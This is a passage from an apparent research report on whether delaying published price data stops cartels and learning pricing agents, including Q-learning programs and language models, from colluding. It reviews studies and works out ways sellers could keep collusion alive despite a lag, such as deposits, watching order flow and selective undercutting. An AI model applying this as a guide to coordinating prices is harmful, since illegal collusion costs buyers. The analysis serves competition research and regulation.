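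This evidence does not contradict the theory of batching, because most of these cartels exchanged separate figures for each member instead of relying on a noisy shared signal. Levenstein and Suslow argue that cartels collect this information to avoid the costly price wars that uncertainty causes.

At least one cartel slowed its reporting. In 1997 the producers of copper plumbing tubes set up a new exchange of aggregate figures through a statistical bureau, at first monthly and later quarterly. Harrington presents the change as one of several attempts to make the figures more accurate, so it is not good evidence that the members wanted slower information.

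We can't tell from these cases whether a shorter reporting interval made a cartel last longer or charge more. Members chose their own intervals, and Levenstein and Suslow observe that cartels monitor more where the incentive to cheat is greater. So frequent reporting could be correlated with instability even if it made cartels more stable. Some cartels also limited the length of contracts, which changed how often members had anything to react to. Harrington warns that the authorities may have caught the less effective cartels, so the successful ones may have worked differently.

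Among the cartels, vitamin B5 comes closest to testing the effect of the lag, because the same firms moved from quarterly to monthly exchanges of sales figures. Its list price rose by almost 25% between October 1991 and April 1993. But the members had agreed to charge that price, and the price of vitamin B2, whose producers monitored sales quarterly, was also rising, so the increase is little evidence of the effect of monthly reporting.

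### Publishing petrol prices

When a government publishes prices, the sellers do not choose the reporting interval. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, contrast two such schemes, both intended to help drivers compare prices. Since 2001, Western Australia's FuelWatch scheme has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day. Germany's competition authority runs a fuel-price database but does not require stations to change their prices at the same time.

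Conjeaud and colleagues describe an academic consensus that FuelWatch led to higher prices and tacit collusion, although scholars and Australia's competition regulator have long disputed its effects. For Germany, however, they cite a 2026 study by Montag and co-authors that found a benefit to competition.

FuelWatch is an awkward test of a reporting lag because its daily timetable could both hinder and help collusion. Rivals cannot respond to a station's price cut until the next day, which should make collusion slightly harder if the threat of retaliation sustains it. But each station is also committed to its price for the day and knows exactly when its rivals will next set theirs. If FuelWatch did raise prices, this shared timetable may have helped stations coordinate more than the one-day wait hindered them. Using simulated sellers, Conjeaud and colleagues likewise attribute a risk of collusion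 to the combination of transparency and simultaneous pricing.

Both schemes also changed who could see the prices, so neither isolates the effect of the lag. Drivers who can compare stations are more likely to switch to a cheaper one, which makes undercutting more profitable, but rivals who see the same list can respond to the cut. The resulting change in prices combines both effects. Comparing the two places doesn't separate them, because FuelWatch also restricts repricing and the markets differ in other ways. A clean test would change only the publication date and keep the same readers and repricing rules.

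## What can an agent recover from old data, and what can it not?

Cartel members, students in experiments and petrol stations all had to act on whatever figures had reached them. An agent can try to offset the lag by estimating the present situation from old data, learning which actions work best when results come late, or punishing cheating soon enough to deter it. Good methods exist for the first two, but they don't shorten the response time k, on which deterrence depends.

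### Working out the present from the last entry

A *Markov decision process* is the standard model of a single agent that acts repeatedly in changing surroundings. In each period the agent observes the current state, chooses an action and receives a reward. The state and the action determine how likely each next state is. *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003) considers agents that observe the state late, whose actions take effect late, or whose costs arrive late. It shows how to convert such a process into one without delays that differs only in having more states.

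The extra states come from the agent's memory of its own actions. If the newest state it has observed is three periods old, the agent adds the three actions it has taken since then and treats the whole list as its current state. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces this method to Bertsekas in 1987, for actions that take effect late, and to Altman and Nain in 1992, for late observations. The list contains everything the agent can know, so an agent that finds the best action for every possible list does as well as the delay allows, though it may still earn less than an agent that observes states without delay.

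The number of states this method needs grows quickly with the lag. Suppose two sellers can each choose among 15 prices, and each reacts to both prices from the previous period. Without a lag, each seller has 15² = 225 possible states. If the log is three periods late, the newest rival price a seller can read is four periods old. The seller knows its own prices from all four periods, so its list holds one rival price and four of its own, which gives 15⁵ = 759,375 possible states.

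| Lag K | Age of the newest rival price | Possible states | Time to meet each state once, at one decision an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 period | 225 | 9 days |
| 1 | 2 periods | 3,375 | 5 months |
| 3 | 4 periods | 759,375 | 87 years |
| 5 | 6 periods | 170,859,375 | 19,500 years |

A program that learns by trial and error must visit a state many times to learn about it. Most states never occur once prices settle, but a program that is still experimenting reaches many of them.

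Even these figures assume that the rival's next price depends only on the previous period's prices. If the rival reads the same late log and reacts to a list of five prices like the seller's, its behaviour also depends on older prices. The seller then has to track 11 prices, which gives about 8.6 trillion states.

The seller may not need the whole list, however. Its decision depends only on its *belief*, the probability that the list implies for each possible present state. In *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, Lee, Kim and Han (2026) calculate the belief by starting from the last observed state and applying the known rules of change once for each later action. They then merge all lists that lead to the same belief. If the surroundings are fully predictable, the merged table is no larger than the table without a delay.

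If the rival always copies the seller's previous price, for example, the seller can work out every price that the log has not yet shown, and 225 states are enough again. If chance is involved, two lists rarely imply exactly the same belief. Lee and colleagues therefore merge lists whose beliefs are close, and derive a limit on how much the agent loses as a result.

### Why the estimate misses a price cut

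These methods depend on the rules of change staying the same. For a seller, those rules must include how its rival sets prices, because the rival is part of the seller's environment. Suppose past entries show that the rival charges the agreed price of 10 in 99 hours out of 100 and undercuts at random in the other. At 6 p.m., the seller reads that the rival charged 10 at noon. The log doesn't yet show the next five prices, so the chance that the rival undercut in at least one of those hours is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

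The seller gets this 5% estimate whether or not the rival undercut at 1 p.m. that day. The estimate changes only at 7 p.m., when the entry for 1 p.m. appears. Until then the seller can't punish selectively. If it cut its price whenever its estimate reached 5%, it would punish an honest rival as often as a cheat, so the rival would gain nothing by being honest.

An estimate of the present is more useful when old data can predict the change. If orders triple every Friday, the sellers can foresee that undercutting will be more tempting then and agree in advance on a lower Friday price. This reduces the temptation, but a seller who cheats on a Friday still has six hours before the others can read about it.

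If a rival is also learning, its pricing rule may have changed since the newest entry. A forecast from old entries would then describe how the rival used to behave.

### Learning from late feedback

So far we have assumed that the agent knows how its surroundings work. Often it has to learn which actions earn high payoffs. Game theorists commonly measure how well it does by its *regret*, which is the total payoff the best single strategy would have earned over all the rounds, given what the others did, minus the agent's own total payoff.

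In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. If the opponent shows heads in 60 rounds out of 100, a player who wants to match would have gained 20 points by always showing heads. If that player gained 5 points, their regret is the difference, 15. The *social regret* is the sum of all players' regrets.

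How fast regret grows matters more than its size in any one match. If regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, it may be 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million. If regret stays below a constant, the average loss per round shrinks much faster. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, social regret per round also limits how far the players' average behaviour can be from equilibrium (Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026, *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays*).

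A simple learner puts more weight on whichever action would have earned the most so far. When both players in matching pennies learn this way, the matching player moves towards heads because the other has shown heads, the other then moves towards tails, the first follows, and the swings get wider. An *optimistic* learner counts the latest round's payoffs twice, using them as a guess about the next round. This makes it change direction sooner, and the swings die out.

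Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025), in *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction*, show how little delay it takes to undo this. Let m be the delay in rounds, with m = 0 for prompt feedback, and let n be the number of extra times that the learner adds the latest payoffs it has. When the learner takes small steps, the swings grow or shrink at a rate proportional to

**m − n + 1/2.**

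| Delay m | Extra weight n | m − n + 1/2 | Swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1/2 | grow |
| 0 | 1 | −1/2 | die out |
| 1 | 1 | +1/2 | grow |
| 1 | 2 | −1/2 | die out |
| 10 | 1 | +9 1/2 | grow |
| 10 | 11 | −1/2 | die out |

A one-round delay cancels the benefit of ordinary optimism, and the social regret again grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of rounds. The proof omits the requirement that probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but simulations that enforce it gave the same result.

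The remedy is to set n = m + 1. To choose its next move, a learner ideally needs the total payoffs up to and including that move, but the last m + 1 entries are missing. It fills each gap with the newest payoffs it has. These are one round out of date for the earliest gap, two for the next, and m + 1 for the last, which adds up to (m + 1)(m + 2)/2 rounds. To control the resulting errors, the learner must shrink its steps by this factor, and the guaranteed limit on social regret rises by the same factor. The factor is 3 for a delay of one round, 21 for five and 66 for ten, growing roughly with m². The limit doesn't grow with the number of rounds, even in games that aren't zero-sum.

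In simulations with a delay of 10 rounds, Fujimoto and colleagues found small regret at weights of 11, 13 and 15, and large, oscillating regret at weights of 9 or less. At a delay of 30 rounds, even a weight of 35 failed because the step size they used was too large for that delay.

With the right weight and small enough steps, the players also converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games, and in larger games made up of zero-sum contests between pairs. *Linear Convergence in Games with Delayed Feedback via Extra Prediction* (2026), a second paper by the same team, analyzes how quickly they converge in a simplified class of two-player zero-sum games without limits on the players' choices. With a total weight of m + 1, the guaranteed time to get a given distance closer to equilibrium grows with m⁵. If the players look further ahead and use a weight of 3m/2 + 1, it grows only a little faster than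 m². Doubling a long delay therefore multiplies the guaranteed time by about 32 with the first weight and by a little over 4 with the second. In simulations, the factors were about 8 and 2.

Esposito and colleagues report that *Optimal Learning in Games under Delayed Feedback* (Zhuang, Tsuchiya and Ito, 2026) reduces the m² growth in regret to roughly m + 1 in two-player zero-sum games, and proves that no method can make regret grow more slowly than in proportion to m + 1. Its learner runs m + 1 copies of an optimistic algorithm in rotation, so that each copy has its last result before its next turn. These copies are in effect the threads that Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers use to split one delayed game into several prompt ones. Both players have to know the delay and follow the same rotation.

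The method of Esposito and colleagues works even when the delay is unknown and varies. When both players use it in a smooth two-player zero-sum game, each player's regret stays below a limit proportional to one plus the largest number of results outstanding at any time. If results reach the players at different times, they tell each other which rounds they have heard about, and each waits to use a result until both have theirs. The sellers in the example with a 12-hour publication deadline coordinated similarly, by waiting until everyone could have read the entry. But telling each other which results have arrived requires a fast channel between the players, which competing sellers may not have.

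### Low regret and high prices

Regret compares what an agent earned with what another strategy would have earned against the moves the others actually made. This treats the others' moves as fixed, so it leaves out retaliation. These theorems therefore don't show that learning programs can restore collusion despite a lag.

The two sellers earn 50 an hour each at the monopoly price, but either could have earned nearly 100 by undercutting the prices its rival actually charged. A cartel works because its members pass up such gains, which count as losses when regret is calculated, so each seller accumulates almost 50 of regret an hour for as long as the collusion lasts. In the logit market, where buyers have favourites, each seller accumulates 0.0742 per period, or about 74 after a thousand periods. Two sellers whose social regret stays below a constant therefore can't be holding the monopoly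 price indefinitely.

The convergence results are even less relevant to collusion, because the players in a two-player zero-sum game have no joint gain to share. Pricing isn't zero-sum. Esposito and colleagues point out that social regret can be negative outside zero-sum and similar games. A low total may then hide a large regret for one player.

The learners in these theorems also know more than most sellers do. Fujimoto and colleagues assume that each player eventually learns what each of its possible actions would have earned, and the other two papers assume similarly detailed feedback. A seller that charged 10 knows what it earned at that price, but to work out what it would have earned at 9, it needs its rival's price and a good model of demand. We can therefore conclude little from these theorems about programs that learn only from their own profits, or about markets where only one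 seller learns in this way.

### Punishing in time

A late entry can still be conclusive. If nobody can alter the log unnoticed and every entry is timestamped, a seller who reads at 6 p.m. that A sold at a price of 9 at noon knows what A did and when, but A has already had six hours of extra profit. The condition for deterrence, δ^k ≥ (g − v)/(g − p), doesn't depend on how well the other sellers can forecast or learn, so sellers who want to collude despite the lag have to change one of the quantities in it.

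The sellers could threaten a harsher punishment, which lowers p. A price war already leaves a seller of identical goods with no profit, but each seller could also put down a deposit and lose it for cheating. For the four sellers with δ = 0.9 and a six-hour response time, the deposit would have to be worth about 16 hours of a seller's collusive profit. A cheat must be unable to withdraw it before the cheating appears in the log. Whoever held the deposits would have to take part in the scheme and be willing to seize them, and an illegal cartel couldn't ask a court to help.

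If buyers have favourites, the sellers could also agree on a price that makes cheating less tempting, which lowers g − v, and combine it with a harsher threat. At δ = 0.95 and a response time of 60 periods, the logit sellers kept only 22% of the extra profit from monopoly when they threatened ordinary competition. If they could credibly threaten to leave a cheat with no profit, they could sustain a price of up to about 1.68 and keep about two-thirds of that extra profit.

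The remaining option is to shorten k. No analysis of old entries can do this, so the sellers need information that reaches them by a faster route.

### Falling sales as an early warning

A seller's own order book may be the fastest way to learn what delayed records don't yet show. Research on delayed decisions often excludes such clues by assumption. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) delays the agent's rewards as long as its observations, because an earlier reward could reveal something about a state the agent has not yet seen. Lee and colleagues make the same assumption for the same reason.

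A seller's profit is this kind of reward. If one of the two logit sellers keeps to the monopoly price while its rival cuts to 1.66, the first seller's market share drops from 36% to 22% and its profit from 0.34 to 0.20 in the same period. If demand is steady, that seller can put its own price and share into the demand formula and solve for the rival's price.

A simple pricing program may not be able to use the clue. It may receive its profit at once and use it to update its estimates, but choose its next price based only on the old prices in its table. It would then learn from the loss but could not respond to it directly.

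Orders usually arrive irregularly, so a seller has to decide how long it can go without an order before suspecting that a rival has undercut it. Suppose orders arrive independently of one another and stop altogether when a rival undercuts. The table shows how long a gap must be for chance alone to produce one at least that long only about once a week.

| Average orders per hour | Suspicious silence | Response time k, with prices set hourly |
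|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 minutes | 1 |
| 4 | 98 minutes | 2 |
| 1 | 5.1 hours | 6 |
| 0.5 | 8.9 hours | 9 |

A busy seller can react long before the six-hour log shows anything, but a seller with one order every two hours would do better to wait for the log.

This can decide whether a cartel survives. The four sellers with δ = 0.9, whose agreement the six-hour log would break up, can tolerate a response time of two hours. If each normally gets four orders an hour, watching their own sales cuts the response time to two hours, and the agreement holds. It holds despite false alarms, which one of the four would raise about every 42 hours. Even if any false alarm started a permanent price war, a seller that complied could expect 2.06 times the group's hourly monopoly profit, compared with 1.9 times for one that cheated. Delaying the log would therefore not prevent collusion in this market.

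The late log would even help such a cartel, because sellers can act on weak evidence if they can correct their mistakes later. When sales stop, they can cut their prices at once, then check the log six hours later to see whether anyone had undercut before the alarm. If nobody had, they go back to charging 10; otherwise the price war continues. A false alarm then costs them a few hours of profit instead of the whole agreement.

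A careful cheat can make the early warning much less useful by offering its lower price to only some buyers. Each rival's orders might then fall from four an hour to only two. The cheat gains half as much per hour, but its rivals have to distinguish cheating from a chance drop in orders. Over six hours each rival would receive about 12 orders instead of 24, which would seldom happen by chance. By then, however, the log includes the first of the cheaper sales and the seller's name, which rivals can't learn from falling orders alone.

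## Do learning pricing agents still reach high prices when their data are old?

The limits on delay worked out so far apply to sellers who weigh the gain from cheating against the later loss. Simple pricing programs instead try out prices and gradually settle on those that have earned the most. A reporting lag may weaken any punishments these programs learn, but it may also change what they learn.

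### How two programs arrived at high prices

Most of the simulations use *Q-learning*, a trial-and-error method. The program keeps a table with one row for each state, such as last period's pair of prices, and one column for each price it can choose. Each cell Q(s, p) holds an estimate of the long-run value of charging price p in state s. When the program charges that price and earns a profit π, it updates the cell:

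**new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, p) + α · [π + δ · (highest Q in the next state)].**

The learning rate α is the weight on the latest experience. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the cell holds 5. If the program earns 0.3 and the best cell in the next state's row holds 5.2, the latest experience is worth 0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2 = 5.24, and the cell rises to 5.036. The program picks prices at random at first, then experiments less over time until it always picks the price with the highest estimate.

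In 2020, Calvano and colleagues simulated two of these programs in the logit market, and the pair earned about 85% of the extra profit from monopoly. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and both prices soon returned to the old level. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a reward-punishment scheme that the programs had learned without any instruction to collude.

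*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that learning takes one million steps, which would be 114 years if prices changed hourly. A firm could train its program in a simulated market beforehand, but the program would then face a rival it had not trained against.

A second simulation, in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021), added noise. The programs chose quantities and saw only the market price, which also depended on random demand. They kept 76% of the extra profit, compared with 84% when demand was steady and they saw each other's output. Random demand lowers profits a little even when the programs can see each other's output. After allowing for this, the researchers put the effect of imperfect monitoring at 8.9 percentage points. The same calculation gives about 18 points when demand varies more.

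As in Green and Porter's theory, a low price started a temporary price war whether the cause was cheating or weak demand. The programs remembered only one period, so they couldn't tell how long a war had lasted. They raised output when the price fell, but not by enough to keep it that low. The price therefore recovered a little each period, and the programs responded less strongly, until the war ended.

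More data didn't always help these programs. When they remembered three periods instead of one, their share of the extra profit fell from 76% to 64.5%. Calzolari and colleagues suspect that the larger table was harder to learn. With steady demand, programs that saw only the market price earned 90% of the extra profit, more than those that saw each other's output, although the price revealed that output exactly. An agent that makes up for a lag by adding its own recent actions to its state also needs a larger table. A lag could therefore reduce learned collusion without weakening the threat of punishment.

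### A direct test with prices four ticks old

Results for agents that see noisy prices immediately are of little use in predicting how agents behave when they see exact prices late. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) left open whether knowing rivals' past prices raises or lowers the risk of collusion. The most direct test of a lag is Tadigotla's simulation, which varies the age of the rival's price while keeping the market the same.

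Two Q-learning programs compete in a logit market. Each sees its own current price, whether costs are high or low, and the price its rival charged either one or four ticks ago. A tick is one period, so seeing a price from one tick ago is the ordinary game with K = 0, and seeing one from four ticks ago means K = 3 and k = 4. The sellers can change their prices every tick or every third tick. Their costs stay constant or fall partway through the test, and the sellers are either identical or differ in both quality and cost. Together with the two ages of price data, these choices give 16 combinations, each simulated in 60 markets, for 960 runs. Tadigotla trained each pair for 150,000 ticks, then switched learning off and ran the pair for 2,000 ticks, starting from competitive prices.

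| Sellers | Costs | Repricing | Joint profit, price 1 tick old | Joint profit, price 4 ticks old | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | constant | every tick | 0.551 | 0.542 | −0.009 |
| Identical | constant | every 3 ticks | 0.551 | 0.548 | −0.003 |
| Identical | falling | every tick | 0.716 | 0.718 | +0.002 |
| Identical | falling | every 3 ticks | 0.702 | 0.707 | +0.005 |
| Unequal | constant | every tick | 0.658 | 0.627 | −0.031 |
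| Unequal | constant | every 3 ticks | 0.664 | 0.630 | −0.034 |
| Unequal | falling | every tick | 0.818 | 0.779 | −0.039 |
| Unequal | falling | every 3 ticks | 0.779 | 0.772 | −0.007 |

For identical sellers, the age of the data made almost no difference. With the prices the programs could choose from, the pair in the first row would earn 0.468 in competition and 0.674 at the monopoly price. By my calculation, the programs gained about 40% of the difference between these profits with fresh data and 36% with old data.

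Unequal sellers earned less with old data in all four comparisons. In three of them, sellers earned about 5% less and buyers gained. If we treat the markets as independent samples, the buyers' gains are between 2.6 and 3.5 standard errors, so they are probably not all due to chance. But Tadigotla didn't plan to test these differences. Also, because quality and cost vary together, we can't tell which of them makes the lag matter.

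The planned test addressed only whether the lag affects buyers differently when sellers reprice less often. For identical sellers with falling costs, the estimated difference was −0.00025, with a 95% interval from −0.040 to 0.039. Old data lowered the buyers' average gain from trade by about 0.009 under both repricing schedules, and these effects cancel in the comparison, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the lag itself. The interval is also wide, allowing a difference of about 6% of the buyers' gain in either direction.

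The study is a small preprint by a single author, and it doesn't show that the programs had finished learning. Prices were still changing late in the test in 882 of the 960 runs, although a pair that has finished learning can also cycle between prices indefinitely. The programs remembered only their current price, so the table stayed the same size and the test couldn't show how a larger table would affect learning.

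The main limitation is that the data were only four ticks old, while in theory sellers can sustain monopoly pricing with data up to about 18 ticks old. Theory therefore predicts that the delay won't change which prices sellers can sustain, and the results for identical sellers fit that prediction. But those results would fit equally well if the programs' prices didn't depend on punishment at all. Tests with data 30 or 60 ticks old would be more informative, because sellers could then no longer sustain the monopoly price.

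### Current prices and averages

Tadigotla's sellers always change their prices simultaneously, and Conjeaud and colleagues show that this matters a great deal. In their simulations, two programs update at random times, and a parameter q sets how often one updates when the other does, from never (q = 0) to always (q = 1).

The first programs tested saw nothing about their rival, but they still reached high prices when their updates coincided, though not through punishment. Suppose each program can charge only a high or a low price. While both charge the low price, they earn little, so their estimates of its value keep falling. If both estimates drop below those for the high price at about the same time, both programs switch, earn more and stay there for a while. If only one can switch, it loses customers to the other and soon goes back. Accordingly, collusion disappeared when updates rarely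 coincided.

Conjeaud and colleagues then showed some programs the rival's current price and others its average price since their own last update, rounded to the nearest price on the list. When updates always coincide, both are the rival's last price, and the programs collude. When updates never coincide, programs that see the current price still collude strongly and respond to a forced price cut in the usual way. Programs that see only the average earn barely more than programs choosing at random and show hardly any sign of learning to punish.

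An average reflects price changes late and imprecisely. Suppose a seller updates at 11:00 and again at noon, and its rival charges 10 until 11:54 and then cuts to 9. The current price at noon is 9, but the average is 9.9, which rounds to 10, so the cut doesn't appear until the seller's next update. If the rival has gone back to 10 by then, the average may still be below 10. Many different price paths can also produce the same average, which may make it hard for the program to learn how to respond.

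This is evidence that stale information can undermine learned collusion, although it doesn't separate the effect of staleness from that of blurring. It also suggests that Tadigotla's small effects may not carry over to sellers who reprice at different times, since learned collusion is most robust when sellers update simultaneously. The evidence is thin, however, because Conjeaud and colleagues ran only ten pairs for each setting in which programs saw the rival's price, compared with 100 for programs that saw nothing.

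### Does punishment hold these prices up?

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a distinction between *genuine* collusion, in which rewards and punishments sustain high prices, and *spurious* collusion, in which prices are high only because the programs have failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable. A reporting lag weakens the threat of punishment, so it should undermine genuine collusion, but it needn't affect spurious collusion.

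Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tried to find out which kind Calvano and colleagues had produced. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market and then switched learning off. Prices averaged about two-thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. A forced price cut also produced the familiar pattern, in which the rival cut its price (1,013 pairs) and prices returned to their old path (1,006 pairs).

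Forcing a program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level had much the same effect. The rival cut its price in 960 pairs, and the old prices then returned. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge, a punishment rule may respond to any departure from the agreed path, including one that benefits the rival, so this result alone doesn't refute the view that the price cuts are punishment.

They also found a simpler explanation for the return to high prices. Once learning stops, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair, so every sequence must eventually repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, all 225 starting points led to the same price or cycle of prices. The old prices would therefore return after any disturbance, whoever caused it. Programs with random tables also returned to their old prices 70% of the time, though they took about 14 periods instead of five.

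A more direct test is whether cheating would have been profitable. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. On average, it raised profit by 0.035 immediately and reduced later profit by 0.208. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated the most profitable sequence of prices against each program's fixed responses. Switching to that sequence raised profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already using the most profitable strategy against their partner.

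These results are compatible because a program forced to cut its price once then follows its own table again, and that table may be a poor guide to pricing after the cut. A seller that had planned the cut could handle the rival's reaction better. The programs never found such plans because they had almost stopped experimenting by the time their prices settled. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the programs never try the profitable deviations.

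Some of the gap may come from incomplete training. In five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the best plan still gained 10.4%. That is a substantial gain, but five pairs is a small sample. The one-period price cut was unprofitable in all five, so the rivals' reactions deterred the most obvious kind of cheating.

Other evidence also supports the punishment reading. In the 2020 simulations, less patient programs (those with a lower δ) kept far less of the extra profit, as we would expect if the threat of future losses held prices up. But δ also appears in the formula that updates the table, so changing it affects how the programs learn as well as how much weight they give future profit.

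Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) are more sceptical still in *Artificial Collusion*. They find that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, but too slowly to matter to a firm. The sellers must also use the same method with the same settings and start at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule the study tries earns more. In their view, this much coordination suggests an explicit cartel agreement. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, *Artificial Collusion* also shows that a price cut followed by a return to high prices can arise from strategies that are neither punishments nor equilibria.

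Even if the punishments are real, they are much milder than the permanent price war assumed in the 18-period limit. If a lag let the average cheat earn its extra 0.035 in each of k periods before the same later losses began, cheating would be profitable at δ = 0.95 once k reached 6. This is the report's own calculation from averages, and a longer price cut might provoke a harsher response. But it suggests that learned punishments may deter cheating only up to a lag of about four periods, just beyond the longest that Tadigotla tested.

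### High prices that belong to the pair

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired programs from different runs. With learning still off, the collusion index, measured on prices, fell from 0.669 to 0.134, because the programs had adapted almost entirely to their own partners.

Each program also faced a scripted rival that charged a high price until undercut and the competitive price from then on. Within four periods, 77% of the programs undercut the rival and permanently lost its cooperation. This shows that the programs had not learned in general that undercutting brings punishment. It is weaker evidence about their behavior in their original pairs, because they had trained against a different rival and could no longer adjust.

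Agents that did not train together partly recover the lost profit if they keep learning. In the noisy market of Calzolari and colleagues, new pairs started with about 40% of the extra profit instead of 75% and passed 60% within a few thousand periods. That would take months if prices changed hourly. A firm that trained its program in advance would therefore have a head start but not a finished collusive strategy.

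The index also fell when the programs had more prices to choose from. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept the amount of training fixed and raised the number of prices from 15 to 50, and the index fell from 0.64 to 0.33. At 200 prices it was 0.23. Each program had more states to explore in the same time, so it learned less about most of them.

### When less information keeps prices high

A reporting lag cannot affect a program that never reads its rival's price. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested several such programs in a market where all buyers choose the cheapest seller. One method, UCB, scores each price by its average profit so far, plus a bonus if the program has seldom tried it, and picks the price with the highest score. Two UCB programs that learned only from their own profits stayed close to the highest allowed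 price. Most other methods eventually reached competitive prices.

Fresh data may even help those methods reach competitive prices sooner. Some programs in the study used the rival's price to calculate what each of their own possible prices would have earned. Two such programs settled on competitive prices within the first 10,000 periods, while pairs that learned only from the profits they actually earned needed a median of 600,000. At one period an hour, that is about 14 months versus 68 years. The programs differed in learning method as well as information, but the comparison suggests that withholding or delaying price data could prolong high prices by making programs slower to discover that undercutting is profitable.

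*Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) shows that firms may prefer slow learning for a related reason. The pricing programs in its model can't punish anyone and always end up charging the competitive price, but firms earn more in the meantime if prices fall slowly. In one example, a firm gains 1 by cutting its price when its rival's price is high and 2 when its rival's price is low. A program that moves quickly to the low price therefore gives its rival more to gain from following. Against a rival with a learning rate of 1, a firm does best with a rate of about 0.91. The model has no reporting lag, but old data might slow learning in a similar way.

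Hiding rivals' prices altogether is like a lag that never ends. In *By Fair Means or Foul*, Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2024) hid them from groups of sellers that used neural networks instead of tables, and report that this made no significant difference to the high prices. But those prices may not reflect successful collusion, so the result may be weaker evidence against delay as a remedy than it seems. When the sellers could see one another's prices, they charged more than the monopoly price on average. That is too high even for a cartel, so their programs may have learned badly.

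Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, study a different kind of secrecy, in which an intermediary knows whether demand is strong or weak and may or may not tell two Q-learning sellers. In theory, patient sellers should earn more when they know, because they can set the right monopoly price for each level of demand. With the study's numbers, their joint profit would average 17 if they knew and 16 if they didn't. Impatient sellers should earn less when they know, because undercutting is most tempting when they know demand is strong. At δ = 0.5, their best joint profit would be 9 with the information and 16 without it.

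The learning programs did the opposite of what equilibrium theory predicts. Patient programs earned more when the intermediary kept the state of demand secret, and impatient ones earned more when the intermediary shared it. The same reversal appeared with logit demand. Wang and Ye warn that restricting shared information could therefore backfire. The intermediary either reveals demand at once or keeps it secret, so their result isn't evidence about prices reported late. It does show that equilibrium theory can predict the wrong direction for learning programs. The size of the table may be part of the reason, since sellers who don't know the state of demand have 121 states to learn about and those who do have 484.

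### Sellers run by language models

How much these results matter in practice depends on which pricing programs firms use. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing. Firms may soon set some prices with large language models, which receive instructions and market data as text and don't need hundreds of thousands of trial periods to respond to a rival.

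In experiments by Fish and co-authors, language models sustained high prices in a market with differentiated products. Each model read the full recent history, including its rival's prices, and set a new price every period. Bichler and colleagues reproduced the high prices and found that they persisted, at a lower level, when buyers chose the cheapest seller.

In another, cheaper arrangement, each model received a summary of past results instead of the full history and set the probability of charging each price only every 25 or 50 periods. When both sellers used this arrangement in the market where buyers buy from the cheapest seller, prices quickly fell to near the competitive level. Slow responses may have contributed, since a seller that reconsiders its prices every 25 periods can take up to 25 periods to answer a price cut.

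To find the cause, Bichler and colleagues started from the set-up of Fish and co-authors and changed one feature at a time. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices high. The two changes that lowered prices most were hiding the rival's price and summarising the history, and prices were much lower when the researchers made both. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each version was run only five times and the results varied widely.

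The models' written notes changed in the same way. With full histories and visible rival prices, 96–99% of the notes discussed the rival, for instance how to avoid a price war. With summaries and hidden rival prices, only 3–6% did. Bichler and colleagues caution that such notes may not reveal what drives a model's choices.

Current price data can help a firm undercut a rival as well as collude with it. In one match, a language model tried to keep its price high against a conventional program that could see that price. The program stayed one or two price steps below and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 periods, the language model abandoned the high price, and both prices fell. Older data would have made it harder for the program to stay just below a changing price.

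A language model can also push prices up against a rival that reads no price data. In another single run, the rival followed a simple rule, raising its price one step after a sale and lowering it one step after a period without one. The language model matched the rival's price from the third period on. Because tied sellers split the customers, the rival kept making sales and raising its price, and both sellers reached the maximum price in period 21. The rival responded only to its own sales, so a delay in publishing prices would not have affected it.

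A fixed lag is milder than either of the changes that lowered prices most in these experiments. It withholds only the newest prices, so a language model could still read that its rival had charged 10 for weeks and that earlier cuts had led to price wars. If models rely on this history to keep prices high, a lag of a few periods may do little to stop them.

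## How long a delay can indirect reciprocity tolerate?

Pricing programs can keep prices high without punishing anyone, but help between strangers depends on agents who read about a refusal and withhold their own help from the refuser. The longest delay this system can tolerate depends mainly on how much the recipient's gain from help exceeds the donor's loss.

### Adding a lag to Nowak and Sigmund's condition

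In 1998 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied a population with two types of agent. Some never help. The others, called *discriminators*, refuse to help any agent that refused when it last had the chance. *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2005) reports their result that discriminators are evolutionarily stable if the chance q that a donor knows the recipient's reputation is greater than c/b, the cost of helping divided by the benefit. *Evolutionarily stable* means that a few agents of the other type cannot do better and spread.

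An agent that always helps honest partners earns b − c per round. One that never helps still receives b from donors who don't know its reputation, an average of (1 − q)b per round. Helping therefore earns more if b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b.

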